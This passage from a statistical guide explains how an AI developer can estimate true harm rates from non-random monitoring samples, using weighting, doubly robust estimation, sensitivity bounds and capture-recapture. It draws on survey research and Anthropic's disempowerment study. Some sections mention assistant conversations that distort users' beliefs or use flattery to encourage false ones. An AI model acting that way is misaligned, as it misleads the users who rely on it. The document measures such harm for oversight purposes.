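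A common mistake is to treat the probability of coming from the monitored sample as the sampling rate and weight by its inverse. Suppose the developer compares the 43,000 reviewed conversations with 43,000 random ones. The random set would contain about 1,720 advice conversations and the monitored sample 10,000, so the classifier would give an advice conversation an 85% probability of coming from the monitored sample. The inverse of that probability is 1.172, but the correct weight is the density ratio, 0.172. Every weight is too large by exactly 1, which has the same effect as averaging the correct weights with equal ones. The estimate would be 0.165%, halfway between the plain average and the truth.

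In *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, Chen, Li and Wu (2018) found this mistake in several earlier proposals for correcting web surveys. In their simulations, the plain average was 28% too high. Weights from the mistaken method left it 14% to 17% too high, while correctly estimated rates brought the error below 0.5%.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

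Instead of modelling which conversations were reviewed, the developer can model harm. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* works in four steps:

1. Divide the log into groups by every combination of the chosen features, even if some groups have few reviews or none.
2. Using the reviewed conversations, fit a regression in which each topic, language and length band raises or lowers the probability of harm. The model treats the effects of, say, the different languages as draws from one distribution and estimates how widely they vary.
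3. Use the regression to predict a harm rate for every group.
4. Multiply each predicted rate by the group's size in the log, add the results and divide by the total traffic.

The second step is a form of shrinkage, with the amount set by the data. Suppose reviewers read 200 advice conversations in one language and find five harmful ones, or 2.5%. The rate for all advice is 1%, and true rates typically differ between languages by about 0.3 percentage points. A rate based on 200 reviews has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the model moves the estimate most of the way toward the overall rate, to about 1.2%. With 10,000 reviews in that language, it would keep about 90% of the difference between the observed rate and the overall rate.

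Shrinkage lets the developer use many more features than simple post-stratification does, but it requires a separate model for each kind of harm, whereas a single set of weights can be used for all of them. Mercer and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because most polls ask about many subjects and would need a model for each, but they note that it may be the best choice when one outcome matters most.

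The statistical model also predicts harm rates for groups with no reviews. If reviewers missed a rare combination of a common language and a common topic, the model can reasonably estimate its rate from similar groups. The prediction can be far off when a whole topic is missing. If a privacy rule had kept reviewers from reading any personal advice, a model fitted to the other topics might predict a rate of about 0.03% for it, or 12 harmful conversations when there were actually 400.

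### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimate combines a model of the sampling rate with a model of harm. Let *m* be the predicted probability that a conversation is harmful and *π̂* its estimated sampling rate. The estimate is

estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of *m* over the traffic + sum of (*y* − *m*)/*π̂* over the reviewed conversations.

It has the same form as the difference estimator, with an estimated rate in place of the known one. The estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the truth as the sample grows, if either model is right:

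- If the harm model is right, *y* − *m* averages zero among reviewed conversations with the same features. The second sum is then close to zero whatever the weights, and the first sum is correct.
- If the sampling model is right, the second sum corrects the errors in the predictions, as in the difference estimator.

In the running example, if the harm model only separates coding from everything else, its predictions add up to 1,677, the same figure as the crude post-stratification. With the correct weights of 40, 20 and 4, the second sum is −1,221 for everyday questions, +244 for personal advice and zero for coding, which brings the total down to 700. If instead the harm model uses all three topics but the sampling model only separates coding from the rest, the predictions already add up to 700. The residuals in each topic add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the total. If both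 models use the crude grouping, the answer is 1,677 again.

In general, the error in a large sample is the sum over the traffic of

(*π*/*π̂* − 1) × (true probability of harm − *m*).

Because the two errors multiply, small ones have little effect on the estimate. If *π̂* is 10% too high and *m* is 10% too low, the estimate is off by only about 1%. But *π*/*π̂* can become very large when *π̂* is close to zero. Suppose the true harm rate in 100,000 coding conversations is 0.02%, but the harm model predicts 0.03%, which makes the estimated number of harmful conversations ten too high. If the sampling model also estimates that these conversations are sampled at a rate of 1/400 when the true rate is 1/40, the correction subtracts 100 and leaves the total 90 too low.

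### When both models are slightly wrong

Kang and Schafer used a simulation to test how much this matters. They drew samples of 1,000 cases and hid the outcome for about half of them. The true mean was 210, but the visible cases averaged 200. The correct models used four features, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. The resulting models were wrong, yet their predictions had correlations of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and standard checks gave little sign of a problem.

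The table gives the root mean squared error over 1,000 samples.

| Method | Only the sampling model is right | Only the outcome model is right | Both slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by fitted rates | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Prediction from the outcome model | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Standard doubly robust estimate | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
| Weighted regression (doubly robust) | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |
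| Fitted-rate groups as extra predictors (doubly robust) | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.10 |

When both models were slightly wrong, the standard doubly robust estimate was far worse than making no correction, which would have given an error of about 10. A few enormous weights caused most of the error. The estimate's median error, which ignores the worst samples, was also higher than that of weighting alone or prediction alone. Other doubly robust methods were much safer, but none of those tested beat prediction alone.

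Defenders of doubly robust methods can argue that the simulation was unusually favorable to prediction, because the slightly wrong outcome model still explained about 80% of the variation in a typical sample and some sampling rates were close to zero. Kang and Schafer acknowledge that a doubly robust method did slightly better than a purely predictive one in an earlier study, where the smallest estimated sampling rates were 0.07 and 0.14 and the outcome models explained about half of the variation.

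Neither case closely resembles harm monitoring. In the running example, topic explains only about 0.5% of the variation in harm labels, because even most advice conversations are harmless, yet correcting for topic removes all of the bias. Removing the bias depends on whether the models capture the features linked to both harm and review. But low sampling rates are normal in monitoring, so the warning about large weights fully applies. A developer should compare the weighted, predicted and doubly robust estimates and, if they differ widely, look at the conversations with the largest weights before publishing any estimate.

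### Working without the log

An outside research group may have conversations that users donated but no access to the developer's log. It can still estimate sampling rates if it has a *reference sample*, a random sample of the traffic with the same features recorded as for the donated conversations. The reference sample needs no harm labels. A developer could release only the topic, language and length of each conversation in it, which would reveal far less about users than the conversations themselves.

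Chen and colleagues use the reference sample in place of the full log. Fitting a logistic regression normally requires a sum over the whole population, and they replace this with a weighted sum over the reference sample. If the reference sample is a random 1% of the traffic, each of its conversations counts as a hundred. For yes-or-no features such as topic, the fitted rates satisfy

number of reviewed conversations with the feature = weighted sum of *π̂* over the reference conversations with the feature.

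The calculation is simple when topic is the only feature. A reference sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 400 on personal advice, which represent 40,000 in the traffic. If the group had labelled 10,000 advice conversations, it would estimate their sampling rate as 1 in 4.

The reference sample can be fairly small. In the running example, using 10,000 reference conversations instead of the log would raise the standard error only from 96 harmful conversations to about 98. With 1,000, it would be about 114. The features must be defined the same way in both samples, or differences in labelling will look like differences in sampling. Public collections of chats are a poor substitute for a random sample of a product's traffic, since their mix of uses can differ.

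When Chen and colleagues left one relevant feature out of the sampling model in their simulations, the weighted estimate was about 25% too high, barely better than the plain average. The doubly robust estimate stayed within 0.2% of the truth as long as one of its two models was right. They did not simulate both models being wrong, which was the case that concerned Kang and Schafer. They also found that the usual standard error for the doubly robust estimate was too small when the sampling model was wrong, so its interval can be too narrow even when the estimate is nearly unbiased.

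### Ignorable selection and overlap

All these methods assume ignorable selection, which means that among conversations with the same recorded features, harmful ones were as likely to be reviewed as harmless ones. They also assume *overlap*, which means that conversations with any combination of features found in the traffic had some chance of review.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer, equate ignorable selection with the assumption of "no unmeasured confounders" in studies of cause and effect. In monitoring, a confounder is anything that makes both harm and review more likely, such as a user's angry tone.

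The developer can check the log for problems with overlap by listing the groups that have traffic but no reviews and looking for fitted sampling rates near zero. A small group may have no reviews by chance. With a sampling rate of 1 in 40, a group of 40 conversations has a 36% chance of getting no reviews, while a group of 200 has less than a 1% chance. The developer should treat a large group with no reviews like any other traffic with a sampling rate of zero.

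The developer cannot use the log to confirm that selection is ignorable, because nobody knows which of the unreviewed conversations were harmful, but can sometimes use it to show that the assumption is doubtful. To do this, the developer leaves a recorded feature out of the correction and checks whether its weighted share in the sample matches its share in the log. Suppose the developer in the running example corrects only for coding versus the rest. Personal advice would then make up 14.3% of the weighted sample but only 4% of the log, so the correction clearly missed something. A match would be reassuring only about that feature. As in the earlier example of user reports, every recorded feature could match while the estimate was still far too high.

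Agreement between methods does not test the assumption either, because they may all lack the same feature. Chen and colleagues applied their methods to a Pew dataset of 9,301 people from volunteer web panels. Of these people, 42% had a university degree, compared with 31% of adults in a large government survey. Weighting, prediction and the doubly robust estimate almost agreed when they used basic features such as age and education, but all three lacked a question on volunteer work. When the researchers added it, the estimated share of people who took part in school groups or service organisations fell sharply.

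Adding features makes ignorable selection more plausible but overlap harder to achieve, since each new feature divides the traffic into smaller groups. The best features to add are those that predict harm. A feature that affects only which conversations are reviewed, such as the reviewer's shift, makes the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

### How much bias do these corrections remove?

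In a Pew study of online opinion polls, Mercer and colleagues found that weighting removed at best about 30% of the bias. They collected more than 30,000 interviews from three panels that people had chosen to join, then compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Without weighting, the estimates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Correcting for age, sex, education, race and region reduced this to about 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6 points at best.

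The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of method. The political features lowered the average bias by a further 1.4 points, while the more complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Features helped most with questions closely related to them. The bias on questions about political engagement, such as voting, fell from 22.3 to 10.6 points, but correcting for political features made estimates of personal finances slightly worse.

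Larger samples barely helped. With raking on all the features, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* (2019), Google's own assessment of its survey product, also found modest gains from weighting, which reduced errors by 10% for Google and 24% for Pew.

*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog reply to the Pew comparison, accepts most of the comparison's findings but defends complex methods, arguing that their main benefit is letting analysts adjust for more variables. A comparison that gives every method the same short list of variables would miss much of that benefit. This seems a fair point for AI monitoring, where a log can supply dozens of variables.

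Developers can probably handle unknown sampling rates better than pollsters can when the developer's own staff or software chose which conversations to review. Those choices depended largely on things like topic, risk score and date, which the log may contain, whereas people join survey panels for reasons nobody recorded. But conversations that users send in as feedback are much more like a volunteer panel.

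Sharma and colleagues had this problem with more than 500,000 pieces of Claude feedback, which they warn may over-represent problematic interactions. They checked whether a change in the mix of subjects could explain the rise in disempowerment potential mentioned earlier. High-risk subjects had become more common, but the rates within those subjects had also risen, so the change in mix could not explain the whole rise.

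They suggest that better models could produce such a rise by making ordinary failures less common. Suppose 1,000 people send feedback on relationship advice, and 50 of their conversations show disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 300 ordinary mistakes that users would otherwise have reported, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 7.1% (50 of 700), although the number of such conversations is still 50. Weighting by subject would not remove this rise, because it happens within one subject.

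The estimate also depends on which kind of feedback sends a conversation to review. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If a developer sent reviewers only thumbs-down conversations, the sample would therefore underrepresent this harm, and matching it to the log by topic, language and length would not correct the shortfall.

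## What if harm itself affected which cases were monitored?

Corrections for unknown sampling rates assume that, within each recorded group, reviewers were as likely to read harmful conversations as harmless ones. Suppose that, in the running example, 4,000 of the 40,000 personal-advice conversations involve a user in crisis. Harm is far more common in these conversations, and reviewers read half of them, compared with two in nine of the rest. The log records the topic but not whether the user was in crisis, so the assumption fails for this group.

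| Personal advice | Conversations | Harmful | Sampling rate | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 4,000 | 328 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 164 |
| Other | 36,000 | 72 | 2 in 9 | 8,000 | 16 |
| All | 40,000 | 400 | | 10,000 | 180 |

The developer still sees 10,000 reviews for 40,000 advice conversations, so post-stratification by topic gives each review a weight of 4. The estimate for advice is then 180 × 4 = 720 harmful conversations instead of 400. Adding the 300 from the other two topics brings the total estimate to 1,020 harmful conversations, or 0.102% instead of 0.070%.

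A crisis made both harm and review more likely, so the reviewers read 45% of the harmful advice conversations but only 25% of the harmless ones. They did not need to know which conversations were harmful for this to happen.

### Why recorded features cannot repair the estimate

A second deployment could have produced exactly the same data:

| | Actual deployment | Alternative deployment |
|---|---|---|
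| Crisis conversations | 4,000, reviewed 1 in 2 | 8,000, reviewed 1 in 4 |
| Other advice conversations | 36,000, reviewed 2 in 9 | 32,000, reviewed 1 in 4 |
| Reviewed (crisis + other) | 2,000 + 8,000 | 2,000 + 8,000 |
| Harmful among reviewed | 164 + 16 | 164 + 16 |
| Harmful in the traffic | 400 | 720 |

The log contains 40,000 advice conversations in both deployments, and the reviewers find the same harm. Any method that uses only the log and the monitored sample must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Reading the reviewed conversations for signs of crisis does not help, because a fifth of them involve a crisis in both deployments. The developer would need to know how many conversations in the full traffic involve a crisis.

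A recorded feature can remove part of the bias if it is related to whether a conversation involves a crisis. Suppose the log records length, and 3,000 of the crisis conversations are among the 8,000 long advice conversations. Post-stratifying on topic and length then gives an estimate of about 921 harmful conversations, which removes roughly a third of the bias. If the text of the traffic still exists, a language model can label the crisis conversations, and the developer can use the correct weights of 2 and 4.5.

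### Meng's decomposition

Meng's formula, described at the start in words, shows how much damage a small amount of selection can do. For a population of *N* conversations of which *n* were reviewed,

sample average − true average = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between being reviewed and being harmful (Meng's *data defect correlation*), and *σ* is the standard deviation of harm (his *problem difficulty*). The middle factor, for data quantity, shrinks to zero as the share of cases reviewed approaches 100%.

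In the example, the sample average for personal advice is 1.8% and the true average is 1.0%. The quantity factor is √(30,000/10,000), or 1.73, and *σ* is 0.0995. The data defect correlation is therefore 0.008 / (1.73 × 0.0995), or about 0.046. In a simple random sample from 40,000 conversations, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.005 (1/√40,000).

The formula also gives an effective sample size that accounts for bias:

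effective sample size = *n*/(*N* − *n*) × 1/*ρ*².

The 10,000 advice reviews estimate the harm rate for advice no better than about 155 randomly chosen ones would. For all traffic, the post-stratified estimate from 43,000 reviews is about as accurate as one from 6,200 random reviews. When the sampling rates were known, the same number of reviews gave an estimate as accurate as one from 70,000 random reviews.

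The error depends on the share of traffic reviewed, not the number of reviews, if *ρ* stays the same. If advice traffic quadrupled and the number of reviews stayed at 10,000, a correlation of 0.046 would produce an error of 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

However, the developer cannot calculate *ρ* from its own data. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that the sample contains only recorded cases, so estimating the correlation requires an outside benchmark. The developer can use Meng's formula to explain an error once the true harm rate is known, but not to correct the estimate beforehand.

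### Surveys of vaccine uptake

COVID-19 vaccination provided such a benchmark because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses administered. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's figures for the share of adults who had received a first dose.

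| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, but its effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10.

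Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted on both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weighting. Its estimate was then 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high. Most of the difference between these two surveys must have come from how they recruited people.

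Both large surveys also overestimated how fast uptake was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. As more people could choose whether to be vaccinated, vaccination may have become more closely related to the traits that make people answer surveys.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their paper, goes further, arguing that because the data defect correlation can rise without any change in sampling, it does not help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. It also objects that the framework ignores errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate the correlation from the total error, which includes effects such as question wording. The objection makes the cause of the errors less certain, but the published estimates were still 14 and 17 points too high. A developer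 with a similar error would need to know whether it came from selection or from the grader, because the remedies differ.

Similar checks elsewhere found large errors too. In India, a survey with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with about 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60 and found that 24 significantly overestimated the rate and five significantly underestimated it. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate, so a developer cannot assume selection always biases an estimate in the same direction.

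### Worst-case bounds

A developer can report the full range of harm rates compatible with the data instead of a single number. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called *partial identification*. The range runs from the rate if every unreviewed conversation was harmless to the rate if every one was harmful.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) illustrates the calculation with six units whose values lie between 0 and 1. Three are observed, with values of 0.1, 0 and 0.2. If the other three are all 0, the average is 0.05, and if they are all 1, it is 0.55. The true average is 0.417, which is within that range but well above the observed average of 0.1.

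The method gives too wide a range to be useful when applied to all traffic in the running example. Reviewers found 192 harmful conversations and left 957,000 unread, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 95.7%. But the developer can apply the worst-case assumption only to advice, the topic where selection is in doubt. If reviewers sampled coding and everyday questions at random, the estimate of 300 harmful conversations for those topics still holds. Advice has at least the 180 harmful conversations that reviewers found, and at most 30,180 if all 30,000 unread ones are harmful. The overall rate is then between 0.048% and 3.05%.

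The lower bound is useful because it does not depend on how reviewers chose the advice conversations. The upper bound assumes that every unread advice conversation was harmful, which is implausible.

A weaker assumption can narrow the range. In the 2025 paper, it is that the average of the unseen values is within some distance *K* of the observed average. With *K* at 1.5 percentage points, the harm rate in unread advice conversations would be between 0.3% and 3.3%, and the overall rate between 0.057% and 0.147%. With *K* at 0.5 points, the overall range would be 0.087% to 0.117%, which misses the true rate of 0.070%. If reviewers had chosen advice conversations at random, the harm rates of the read and unread ones would almost always have differed by less than about 0.3 points, so *K* has to be larger than that to allow for selective review.

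### When sampling rates differ by at most a stated factor

Developers may find it easier to judge how much more often reviewers read some conversations than others. In *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, Aronow and Lee (2013) let the unknown sampling rates take any values between two limits and calculate the lowest and highest Hájek estimates that could result. They apply the method to needles collected by a syringe programme in New Haven, Connecticut.

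In the running example, suppose no advice conversation was more than 2.25 times as likely to be reviewed as another. This is the true ratio between crisis and other conversations, though the developer does not know that. The Hájek estimate depends only on the relative weights, so one can set the smallest weight to 1 and the largest to 2.25.

1. The estimate is highest when all 180 harmful conversations have a weight of 2.25 and the 9,820 harmless ones a weight of 1. The harm rate for advice is then 405 / (405 + 9,820), or 3.96%, which is about 1,584 conversations.
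2. The estimate is lowest with the weights reversed. The rate is then 180 / (180 + 22,095), or 0.81%, which is about 323 conversations.
3. Adding 300 for the other topics gives an overall harm rate between 0.062% and 0.188%.

For yes-or-no labels, this means multiplying or dividing the observed odds of harm by the factor. For severity scores, the weights that produce the extreme estimates switch between large and small at a cut-off. The highest estimate gives the large weight to every score above the cut-off and the small weight to every score below it. One can find the right cut-off by trying each in turn.

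The range of 0.062% to 0.188% ignores sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval. Extending each end by about two standard errors gives roughly 0.044% to 0.21%. Reviewing more conversations in the same way would shrink these extensions but leave the original range unchanged.

Outside information can narrow the range of possible harm rates. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this using facts about the population, such as response rates and the averages of recorded features. Suppose the product shows a helpline banner when a user appears to be in crisis, and the developer kept only a monthly count of banners. If the developer estimates from that count that there were between 3,000 and 6,000 crisis conversations, it can combine this estimate with the harm rates among reviewed conversations, 8.2% for crisis and 0.2% for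 the rest. The overall harm rate is then between 0.062% and 0.086%, assuming that harmful crisis conversations were no more likely to be reviewed than harmless ones.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows Aronow and Lee's range by making assumptions about the shape of the outcome distribution, such as symmetry. These assumptions might suit a severity score, but the harm rate fully determines the distribution of a yes-or-no label, leaving nothing else about its shape to assume.

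### The factor at which a conclusion would change

Nobody can read the right factor from the data, so a developer should show the results for several:

| Largest ratio of sampling rates within advice | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (ignorable selection) | 0.102% |
| 1.5 | 0.078%–0.137% |
| 2.25 | 0.062%–0.188% |
| 3 | 0.054%–0.238% |
| No limit | 0.048%–3.05% |

A single figure, the smallest factor that could overturn a particular conclusion, is often more useful. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the harm rate is below 0.15%.

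1. A rate of 0.15% means 1,500 harmful conversations, of which 1,200 would be in advice. That is 3% of advice, or odds of 0.0309.
2. The observed odds are 180 / 9,820, or 0.0183.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.7.

The data therefore support the claim only if the developer can assume that no advice conversation was more than 1.7 times as likely to be reviewed as another. With a larger factor, the claim may still be true, as it is here, but the data no longer rule out a rate of 0.15%. The claim that the harm rate is above 0.05% is much safer, because only a factor of about 3.6 or more would put it in doubt. If last month's rate was known to be 0.070%, a factor of 1.8 could explain the whole apparent rise to 0.102%.

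The developer can judge whether 1.7 is large by comparing it with how strongly recorded features affected review. Topic alone changed the sampling rate by a factor of ten, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 4, so something else about a conversation could probably change it by a factor of 1.7. A hidden influence that large would be less plausible if language and length hardly mattered among advice conversations and reviewers chose conversations without seeing the text.

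If the developer is sure that reviewers favoured harmful conversations, it can discard the upper half of the range. For a factor of 2.25, that leaves 0.062% to 0.102%. But the developer should base this on knowledge of how reviewers chose conversations, since harm does not always attract attention. As noted earlier, users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions.

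### Random conversations and user feedback at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, published in January 2026, used a random sample to measure how common the problem was and user feedback to measure how it changed. The user feedback is much more exposed to selection than the random sample.

For the first part, Sharma and colleagues drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A cheap screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.35%). Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe potential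 for distorted value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

Users' willingness to report a conversation could not affect these rates because the conversations were drawn at random, but grading errors still could. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, the screener removed 11.7% of those that the full classifiers rated as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it removed the same share of such conversations from ordinary traffic, their true rate would be about 13% higher than measured.

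Errors between severity levels could matter more. Opus 4.5 matched a human labeller exactly in 74% of 350 ratings and was within one level in 96%. Moderate reality distortion potential occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. If one in twenty of those conversations were wrongly rated severe, the errors would make up about a quarter of all cases rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

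The random sample covered only one week, so it could not show a trend. The rising trend comes entirely from the feedback data, which consist of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic says these data probably over-represent both notably helpful and notably problematic conversations. In its test, the screener kept about 22% of the feedback conversations, nearly three times the share it kept in the random sample, which suggests how different the two sources are.

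This kind of difference does not necessarily create a false trend. Suppose users are always three times as likely to rate a conversation with disempowerment potential as one without it. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the rate in the feedback rises from 2.9% to 5.8%. The feedback overstates the rise in percentage points but still shows that the rate doubled. The trend is misleading when users' relative tendency to rate such conversations changes. If the rate in the feedback doubled from 3% to 6%, a doubling of that tendency could explain the whole increase.

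Sharma and colleagues cannot rule out such a change. Besides the drop in feedback about ordinary failures discussed earlier, they suggest that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or that users may have become more comfortable disclosing their problems. The increase roughly coincided with the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. The feedback is a good reason to look for a similar increase in ordinary traffic, but it is weak evidence that one occurred.

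### Incident reports without a denominator

An additional problem with public databases of AI incidents is that nobody knows how much use the reports came from. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled.

Self-driving vehicles are the main exception. Regulators know how many miles they drive and require companies to report crashes, so they can calculate crashes per million miles. For deepfakes, nobody records how many synthetic images people make, and people don't agree on whether to count images, viewers or opportunities for fraud. In hiring, we can't work out how many decisions automated tools influence just from knowing that nearly all large employers use them.

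Even where the data exist, the choice of denominator changes the rate. Santoro lists three possible denominators for medical AI: every output of the system, every clinical decision it informs, and every patient encounter in which it is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries could look very rare or fairly common.

A developer can count its product's total conversations from its log, but it also needs to know what share of the harmful ones users report. Suppose users report 10% of the 700 harmful conversations in the running example. Dividing 70 reports by a million conversations gives 0.007%, a tenth of the true rate. If a news story then prompts users to report 20% of harmful conversations, the reported rate doubles while traffic and harm stay the same. Crash rates for self-driving vehicles are informative because the miles are known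 and reporting is mandatory.

Confirmed reports do provide a lower bound. If reviewers verify 70 harmful conversations, there were at least 70, however users decided what to report.

### Capture-recapture between two reporting channels

If harm can be reported through two separate channels, the overlap between their reports can help estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

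Suppose users use a button to report 140 of the 700 harmful conversations, and 70 of the 700 lead to complaints to customer support. Fourteen conversations were both reported with the button and complained about.

1. Of the 70 harmful conversations known to support, the button also caught 14, or 20%.
2. If the button caught 20% of all harmful conversations too, its 140 reports imply a total of 140 / 0.20 = 700.

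The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. The estimate requires both lists to cover the same period, and staff to match reports of the same conversation correctly and remove false reports. A missed match reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The estimate is also imprecise when the overlap is small. Here its standard error is about 160.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two channels are independent, meaning that a conversation reported through one is no more likely to be reported through the second. This can fail even if using the first channel doesn't influence any user's later reports. Suppose 200 of the harmful conversations contain obvious harm and 500 contain subtle harm, such as flattery that encourages a false belief.

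| Type of harm | Harmful conversations | Button reports | Support complaints | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Subtle | 500 | 40 | 20 | 1.6 |
| All | 700 | 140 | 70 | 26.6 |

Within each type, the channels are independent. But obvious harm makes up most of both lists, so they overlap more than they would if the channels were independent overall. The combined estimate is therefore 140 × 70 / 26.6, or 368, about half the true number. Estimating each type separately gives 200 and 500, which is correct on average. In practice, the estimate for subtle harm would depend on one or two matching reports, and some months would have none.

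Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If people who have already pressed the button read on the support page that they don't need to write in, the overlap might fall from 14 to 7. With the other counts unchanged, the estimate would double to 1,400.

If a conversation in one list is *c* times as likely as the average harmful conversation to be in the other list, the estimate is the true total divided by *c*. In the example with obvious and subtle harm, the button caught 38% of the conversations known to support but 20% of all harmful ones, so *c* is 1.9 and the estimate is 700 / 1.9.

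A developer cannot estimate *c* from two lists alone, because that requires knowing how many harmful conversations appear in neither. Adding a third channel makes it possible to model dependence between pairs of channels, but the developer still has to assume something about the cases that all three missed. Subtle harm that users do not recognise may not appear in any of the channels. With two channels, the developer can instead report a range. If *c* is between 1 and 2, an estimate of 368 means that there were between 368 and 736 harmful conversations.

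## How can a corrected harm rate be checked?

The easiest check on a corrected harm rate requires no new reviews. The developer adds up the weights of the reviewed conversations for each topic, day or language and compares each total with the number of such conversations in the log. If the weights are right, the two numbers should differ only by chance.

This check is good at catching mistakes in the recorded sampling rates. In the earlier example, the sampling rate for personal advice tripled in mid-month, and giving every review a weight of 4, based on the monthly average, turned 400 harmful conversations into an estimated 520. Those weights add up to the correct 40,000 conversations for the month. The mistake shows up in the half-month totals, where the weights add up to 10,000 and 30,000 but the log has 20,000 conversations in each half.

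The check is informative only for features the developer did not use to set the weights. Post-stratified weights always reproduce the topic counts, because the developer calculated them to do so. For other features, some mismatch is normal. If the million conversations in the running example are spread evenly over 30 days, each day's weighted total should be about 33,300, with a standard error of about 1,000. One or two days will probably be off by more than 2,000 by chance, but a day that is off by 10,000 needs another explanation.

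A correction can pass these checks and still be badly wrong, because the checks don't use the harm labels. In the hidden-selection example, where reviewers favoured users in crisis, the 10,000 advice reviews, each with a weight of 4, add up to exactly the 40,000 advice conversations. If crises are equally common every day, the daily totals match too. Yet the estimated harm rate is 0.102% instead of 0.070%.

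A more demanding version of this check compares totals for something closely related to harm, such as a classifier's flags. Suppose a classifier runs on all the advice traffic and flags half of the 4,000 crisis conversations and 1% of the other 36,000, for a total of 2,360. The reviewed sample includes 1,080 flagged conversations, which represent 4,320 after weighting. The gap between 4,320 and 2,360 is far too large to be chance, so reviewers must have favoured conversations with some feature that the weights don't account for.

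Fixing the mismatch removes only part of the bias. If the developer post-stratifies advice on the flag as well, the flagged total matches by construction, and the estimate for advice falls from 720 harmful conversations to about 592. The true number is 400, so 60% of the original bias remains even though the check now passes.

### Sampling a labelled dataset many times

If every conversation in a dataset already has a label, the developer can test the whole correction against a known answer:

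1. Treat the dataset as the traffic and calculate its true harm rate.
2. Draw a monitored sample from it, using the same uneven sampling rates as in practice.
3. Calculate the corrected harm rate and its 95% interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Record the average error (the bias), the root mean squared error, and the share of intervals that contain the true rate, which statisticians call the *coverage*.

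Few developers have human labels for a million conversations, but they can use an automatic grader's labels instead. These labels define the true rate for the exercise, so they only need to mark harm with a realistic frequency and pattern. Synthetic data can also work, as in the Pinterest simulations described earlier. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used labelled datasets in this way in their experiments on stratified importance sampling, with 250 to 1,000 draws for each design.

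For the running example, the bias would be close to zero and the root mean squared error about 96 harmful conversations. The usual normal interval would contain the true rate in about 93% of draws, close to the intended 95%, but it would lie entirely below the true rate in about 6% of draws and entirely above it in fewer than 1%. Most of the intervals that are too low come from months in which reviewers find at most one harmful coding conversation. A developer who uses the upper end of the interval to claim that harm is below that level would be wrong about 6% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

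The number of repetitions limits how precisely the exercise can measure coverage. With 500 draws, an estimated coverage of 95% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the trimmed intervals described earlier, with 88% coverage, fall short of 95%, but not to distinguish 95% from 94%.

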